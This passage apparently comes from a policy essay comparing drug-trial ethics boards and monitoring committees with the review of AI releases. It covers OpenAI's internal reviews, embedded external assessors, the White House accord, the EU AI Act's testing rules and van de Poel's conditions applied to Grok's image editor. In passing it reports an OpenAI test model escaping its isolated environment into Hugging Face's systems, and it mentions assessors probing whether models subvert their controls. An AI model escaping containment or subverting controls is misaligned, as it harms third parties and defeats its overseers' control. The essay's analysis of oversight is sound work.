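A researcher who wants to test a drug on people must first get an ethics review board to approve a detailed plan. The board checks that the plan keeps risks as low as it reasonably can, that the expected benefits justify the remaining risks, and that volunteers will understand what they are agreeing to. Under the Common Rule, a board has at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other connection to the institution. Members may not vote on studies in which they have a conflicting interest. Most of the other members may be colleagues of the researcher, though, and a drug company often pays for the review. A board is therefore independent in the fairly modest sense that its members did not design the study and should not gain from its going ahead.

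Large trials usually also have a data monitoring committee, made up of doctors and statisticians who do not work for the sponsor. The committee sees the results as they come in, including which patients got which treatment, while the sponsor and the trial's doctors normally do not. The committee and the sponsor agree in advance how strong the evidence of harm or benefit must be before the trial stops. They need such a rule because repeated checking makes false alarms more likely. Someone who checks ten times, using the ordinary 5% threshold each time, has about a 19% chance of finding a difference between two identical treatments.

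In December 2006, a monitoring committee told Pfizer that 82 patients taking its new cholesterol drug, torcetrapib, had died, compared with 51 patients not taking it. The trial had about 15,000 patients, split evenly between the two groups, so a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. Pfizer had spent about $800 million on the drug but abandoned it within days. Such committees formally only advise, but a sponsor that ignored their advice would have to explain itself to its regulator and to the ethics boards.

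Rules on injuries are weaker. The Declaration of Helsinki, an international code for medical research, requires compensation and treatment for subjects whom a study harms. American regulations require researchers only to tell subjects in riskier studies whether either would be available if they were injured.

### OpenAI's internal reviews

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's process from a model's training to its public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. Before a release, the company tests the model more widely and publishes the results. Outside organisations also test the most capable models.

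Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for dangerous capabilities, and the company's leaders may approve or reject its recommendations. The Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can halt a release. It is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinises OpenAI's restructuring, quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and had often asked for more data before a final review.

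So OpenAI does have reviewers who can refuse a release, and they have at least said "not yet". Under an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the company's directors must also base safety and security decisions only on its mission, not on shareholders' financial interests. The mission is to benefit all of humanity, which includes people who never use ChatGPT. But the foundation owns a large stake in the company, so the committee belongs to an organisation that gains financially if the releases succeed. No committee member has the job of representing the victims of fraud or the people in altered photographs.

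OpenAI has also begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to continue. Airlines and nuclear plants use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that AI developers will struggle to match the rigour of those industries. Its guidelines apply to training, which makes sense after an OpenAI model under test broke out of its isolated environment in July 2026 and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. But a safety case for training provides little evidence about how the public will use the finished model. In the nuclear industry, a regulator reviews the safety case and can reject it, whereas OpenAI's reviewers are mostly its own employees.

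### Assessors inside the companies

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it calls "embedded assessors" (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Their staff will work with company systems that outsiders don't normally see. Apollo, for instance, is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

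Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement that gives Transluce's staff six weeks to examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides on requests for further access. Transluce takes no payment and controls what its report says, but it may not publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. OpenAI can also request the removal of non-public information from the published version, though its Safety and Security Committee receives the complete report. Transluce can say publicly if the redactions weaken its conclusions.

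*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further restriction on Apollo, which can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations.

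Anthropic has gone further on access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR access comparable to an employee's. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic can't veto their reports. Anthropic can still redact them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up.

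This is a reasonable worry, and monitoring committees in drug trials also keep their data secret, but a regulator backs those committees. An assessor that can't block a release must persuade the company or warn the public, and readers will find it hard to judge a warning when most of the evidence is missing.

The assessors also examine only some of the risks. OpenAI's four assessors are concentrating on models during training and internal use, and METR's report on Anthropic covered how much AI is speeding up AI development. Such work can protect third parties, including the next company whose systems a model might enter, but it can't show how many people a released model helps to defraud.

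Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) defends focusing external review on the early stages of development. Outsiders used to test only the final version of a model, shortly before release. The paper rightly argues that this could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. The incident shows that approval before release can come too late to protect some third parties. Other harms appear only after release, so a good system of review would have to cover both development and the period after release.

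### Auditors under the White House accord

In September 2026 six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe its commitments as voluntary. On 3 December the government and the companies set deadlines for some of these commitments. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and that the deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which called the accord nonbinding.

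It is too early to judge these audits. Companies also hire their own financial auditors, and investors still find financial audits useful, largely because the law specifies what an auditor must check and punishes those who sign false accounts. An AI auditor would need similar standards, but the accord's standards are not due until after the companies have chosen their auditors.

| Review | Who chooses the reviewers | Power to block | What they may publish | Voice for third parties |
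|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trial | Institution or sponsor, under legal rules | The ethics board can refuse approval; the monitoring committee advises | Usually little; interim results stay secret | An unaffiliated board member, but nobody specifically for bystanders |
| OpenAI's internal review | OpenAI and its parent nonprofit | Leaders and the board committee can stop a release | OpenAI decides | Only the directors' general duty to the mission |
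| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | None in the terms announced | Reports, subject to redaction | None |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | None announced | Reports, subject to redaction but not veto | None |
| Auditors under the accord | Each company | None announced | Not yet known | None announced |

Step 4 therefore holds only in a narrower form. The developer is no longer the only one who examines a powerful model before the public gets it. But the developer doesn't need approval from any outsider in this table to release a model, and the reviewers who can stop a release belong to the developer or its parent company.

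The bigger gap comes after release. OpenAI's staff and software look for users attempting cyberattacks or copying its models, but no independent committee regularly receives figures on how people are affected and compares them with a limit set in advance. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞, but it has not announced how much harm to the public would make it order a product stopped. People injured through a chatbot mostly have to sue, as Suzanne Adams's estate has done.

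### Europe's rules for tests on people

The European Union's AI Act, which Mollen took as his model, comes closest to extending trial rules to AI. Article 60 covers real-world tests of high-risk systems that are listed in the Act and not yet on the market, including tools for policing, hiring staff, marking exams and deciding on welfare benefits. Once the company has submitted its plan and registered the test, a national authority has 30 days to respond. If it doesn't, the company may usually go ahead. Qualified people must oversee the test, which may last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more.

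Article 61 requires the company to get people's consent before they take part, after telling them the purpose of the test, how long it will last, what inconvenience it may cause and how to have a decision reversed. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the company to delete their data. The main exception is for law enforcement authorities, which may skip consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. In that case, the test must not harm the people in it, and the authorities must delete their personal data afterwards.

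These rules protect some third parties. If a company tests software that ranks job applicants, the employer is the user, but the software judges the applicants, so the applicants would presumably have to consent. The rules don't protect someone who receives a fraudulent message from a user, because she takes no part in the test.

The articles on testing appear to have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. In July the EU postponed most duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported, but those duties are in a different chapter. This is a little perverse, because until the postponed duties apply, a company can avoid the testing rules by selling its system without testing it first.

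Articles 60 and 61 cover temporary tests before a system goes on the market, so they do not apply to a general release. Most chatbots are not on the high-risk list anyway. A company might therefore need written consent from 40 job applicants to test a hiring tool but no consent to release a chatbot to 40 million people, even if it expects to learn more from the chatbot.

The Act has other rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company plans to follow them. Developers must assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, but developers don't need its approval before releasing one.

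### Review boards for companies and for society

In a 2013 essay for the Stanford Law Review's website, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, proposed that companies that study their customers set up "consumer subject review boards". This was the year before the row over Facebook's experiment on its users' moods. The boards would be voluntary, small internal committees, with members trained in different fields, and would judge projects by principles like those of the Belmont Report. They might help companies avoid scandals, and regulators could perhaps treat approved projects more leniently.

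A board of this kind might have helped in April 2025, when the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected to HH and lost the argument. An internal committee with the power to delay the update could have asked what evidence would settle the dispute. But Calo focused on how companies treat their customers. A board that followed his proposal literally would protect users and have no particular reason to consider non-users such as Suzanne Adams.

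Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the Ethics and Society Review, which they designed at Stanford University specifically for harm to people outside a study. The review works with a university institute that funds AI research. Applicants add a short statement about the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. In one example, a team building software to keep students from dropping out might notice that the software could learn to concentrate on the students who are easiest to keep. The team might then bring in an expert on marginalised students and check that the software works for different groups.

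After the institute picks the proposals it wants to fund, a panel of academics from fields such as medicine, philosophy and computer science reads the statements and talks to the applicants about any problems. The institute releases the money only when this review is complete. The panel can recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It sent comments back at least once to all the large projects and 29% of the small ones. The comments were most often about harm to minority groups, planning that left out the people affected, possible misuse, and unrepresentative data. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

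This is encouraging, but the researchers were reporting their own reactions to a process that controlled their grants, and a project can change without becoming safer. The results show that such a review is practical and tolerable, but not how much harm it prevents, because nobody compared the reviewed projects with similar ones that had no review.

The method depends on holding back something the applicants want. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could hold back staff positions in the same way. An AI developer could also hold back computing power until a team had answered the panel's questions, so that the discussion would happen while the design was still easy to change.

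### Van de Poel's sixteen conditions

Reviewers also need criteria for judging a release. Van de Poel drew his sixteen conditions from the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the Common Rule's criteria for approving a study. He grouped their requirements under four principles of medical ethics, then adapted each to technologies whose effects are not yet well understood.

Seven conditions concern avoiding harm. Developers should use other reasonable ways of learning first, monitor the risks while respecting privacy, and be able and willing to change or stop the experiment. They should contain risks as far as is reasonable, scale up deliberately, and keep the arrangement flexible so that society does not get stuck with the technology. The seventh condition, from Wildavsky, is to avoid experiments that weaken society's ability to recover from surprises.

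Two conditions concern doing good. It must be reasonable to expect some benefit to society, and it must be clear who is responsible for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment. Unlike a medical board, van de Poel does not require developers to show that the benefits outweigh the risks, because nobody knows enough about a new technology to compare the two. The first condition is therefore easy to meet, since almost any product can promise some benefit.

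Van de Poel's four conditions on autonomy replace individual consent. The people in the experiment should know about it, have some influence over it and be able to withdraw, and a democratically legitimate body should approve it. This public decision replaces approval by the expert ethics committee that the Declaration of Helsinki requires. Since a majority might approve an experiment that sacrifices a few people, he adds three conditions of justice: protection for vulnerable people, a fair distribution of risks and benefits, and reversal of harm or, where that is impossible, compensation.

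### The conditions applied to Grok's image editor

Grok's image editor is a good test case because much is known about how it affected people who weren't using it. In the table, the people in the photographs count as subjects of the experiment, even if they never used Grok.

| Condition | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No other reasonable way to learn | Unmet | Staff could have tried to misuse the editor on photographs of volunteers |
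| 2. Monitoring, with privacy | Unknown | X hosted the images, but the public estimates came from outsiders |
| 3. Able and willing to adapt or stop | Partly met | xAI restricted the feature, but only after 11 and then 16 days |
| 4. Risks contained | Unmet | Barriers to undressing people came after the release |
| 5. Deliberate scaling up | Unmet | The limit to paying users followed the wide release |
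| 6. Flexible, no lock-in | Met | xAI ran the editor itself and could change it quickly |
| 7. Resilience preserved | Unknown | Nobody has measured any lasting effect on trust in photographs |
| 8. Social benefit reasonable to expect | Partly met | Photo editing is useful; undressing strangers is not |
| 9. Clear responsibilities | Unmet | X said only users were responsible for images that it alone could block |
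| 10. Subjects informed | Unmet | Nobody warned the people in the photographs |
| 11. Democratic approval | Unmet | Governments became involved after the harm |
| 12. Subjects have influence | Partly met | They had no say in the design, though complaints preceded the limits |
| 13. Subjects can withdraw | Unmet | Removing one's own photograph does not stop others from using a copy |
| 14. Vulnerable people protected | Unmet | The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated about 23,000 sexualised images of children |
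| 15. Fair distribution | Unmet | Users had the fun, and mostly women bore the harm |
| 16. Harm reversed or compensated | Unknown | Copies remain in circulation, and the courts may yet award compensation |

Only one of the sixteen conditions is clearly met, three are partly met, nine are unmet and three are unknown. This total is only a rough guide, because van de Poel treats each condition as a duty that a stronger reason can override, not as an item on a checklist, and says people may revise the list as they learn from using it. The conditions also overlap. If xAI had tried the editor on volunteers' photographs and blocked undressing before the release, it would have met conditions 1 and 4 and avoided most of the problems under conditions 10 and 13 to 16. For example, people would have had much less need to withdraw from an editor that could not undress them.

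Some verdicts are debatable. For example, Steel might consider condition 11 met for an ordinary lawful product, though probably not for this one.

Grok's editor was also an unusually careless release. OpenAI's GPT-4o update in April 2025 would do better on the conditions about harm, because OpenAI ran an A/B test and withdrew the update quickly. It would do little better on autonomy, since no public body approved the release and the people in the test apparently hadn't volunteered. A careful company can meet most of the conditions about harm by itself, but it needs democratic approval from a public body, as Waymo did from California.

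### Whether review would be too slow

Developers sometimes release several models in a year, so a model could be replaced before a six-month review ended. But some reviews can be shorter. In the United States, a drug company may start its first trial of a new drug on people 30 days after it applies, unless the regulator objects. Article 60 of the EU AI Act also gives authorities 30 days to respond to an application. Developers already spend weeks on their own tests, and reviewers could work during that time.

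Boards could also match the length of a review to the risk. A change to a chatbot's tone might need only a quick check of what the company plans to measure, while a feature that alters photographs of real people would justify a longer review. Reviewers would need to be careful about treating tone changes as low risk, because HH was also a change of tone.

A developer should never have to wait for approval to withdraw a dangerous version of a model. American research rules let investigators change an approved study without permission when this is needed to remove an immediate danger to the subjects. Developers could have the same freedom to restrict a model, and would need approval only to expand its use again.

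The more serious worry is that review will take time without making anyone safer. Mollen concedes that there is little evidence on whether it reduces harm. A government could start by requiring review for a few kinds of release and comparing the injuries they cause with those from similar releases elsewhere. This would also be an experiment, so van de Poel's conditions would apply to it.

### What medical boards leave out

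Sending AI releases to existing ethics boards would work badly. Under the Common Rule, a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Bernstein and colleagues point out that boards also tend to decline projects that study algorithms rather than people, so most AI research never reaches them. A board used to protecting volunteers could spend months improving a chatbot's consent form without ever asking about fraud. The US committee's advice to consider people outside a study would help, but boards don't have to follow it.

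There is a good reason for the restriction, though. The rule gives effects on public policy as an example of long-range effects, and a few professors should not be able to stop a study of the minimum wage because they dislike the laws it might lead to. Similarly, if a review board could block an AI model because it might put translators out of work, an unelected committee would be making economic policy.

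A board could instead concentrate on fairly direct harms to identifiable kinds of people, such as fraud, sexual images and hacking. It could ask what the developer did to prevent each one and how victims can report it. Parliaments are better placed to decide what to do about jobs, schools and the quality of public debate. Some harms fall between the two, such as a chatbot that makes many people slightly lonelier. For these, a board could at least insist that somebody measures the effect.

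### Who could approve a worldwide release

No existing body can approve a release on behalf of everyone. The White House accord is not binding, and even if it were, it would give people in Nigeria no say. A global regulator might eventually be worth having, but governments would probably take years to agree on one.

Drug companies operate without a global regulator. Each country decides which medicines can be sold there, and smaller countries often rely on assessments by larger ones. AI developers could also release models country by country when the models run on the developers' own computers, since they can switch a function off in one country and leave it on elsewhere. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy when the country intervened in 2023. A country with few experts could accept another's technical findings and still decide for itself what to allow.

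Approval by country would protect users better than third parties. If Brazil rejects a voice-cloning tool and Portugal accepts it, someone in Lisbon can still use it to call a grandmother in São Paulo in a cloned voice. Neighbouring governments could agree on common limits for functions that are easy to use against people abroad, as they already do for some kinds of pollution. Downloadable models are even harder to control, because the first country to permit their release effectively decides for all the others.
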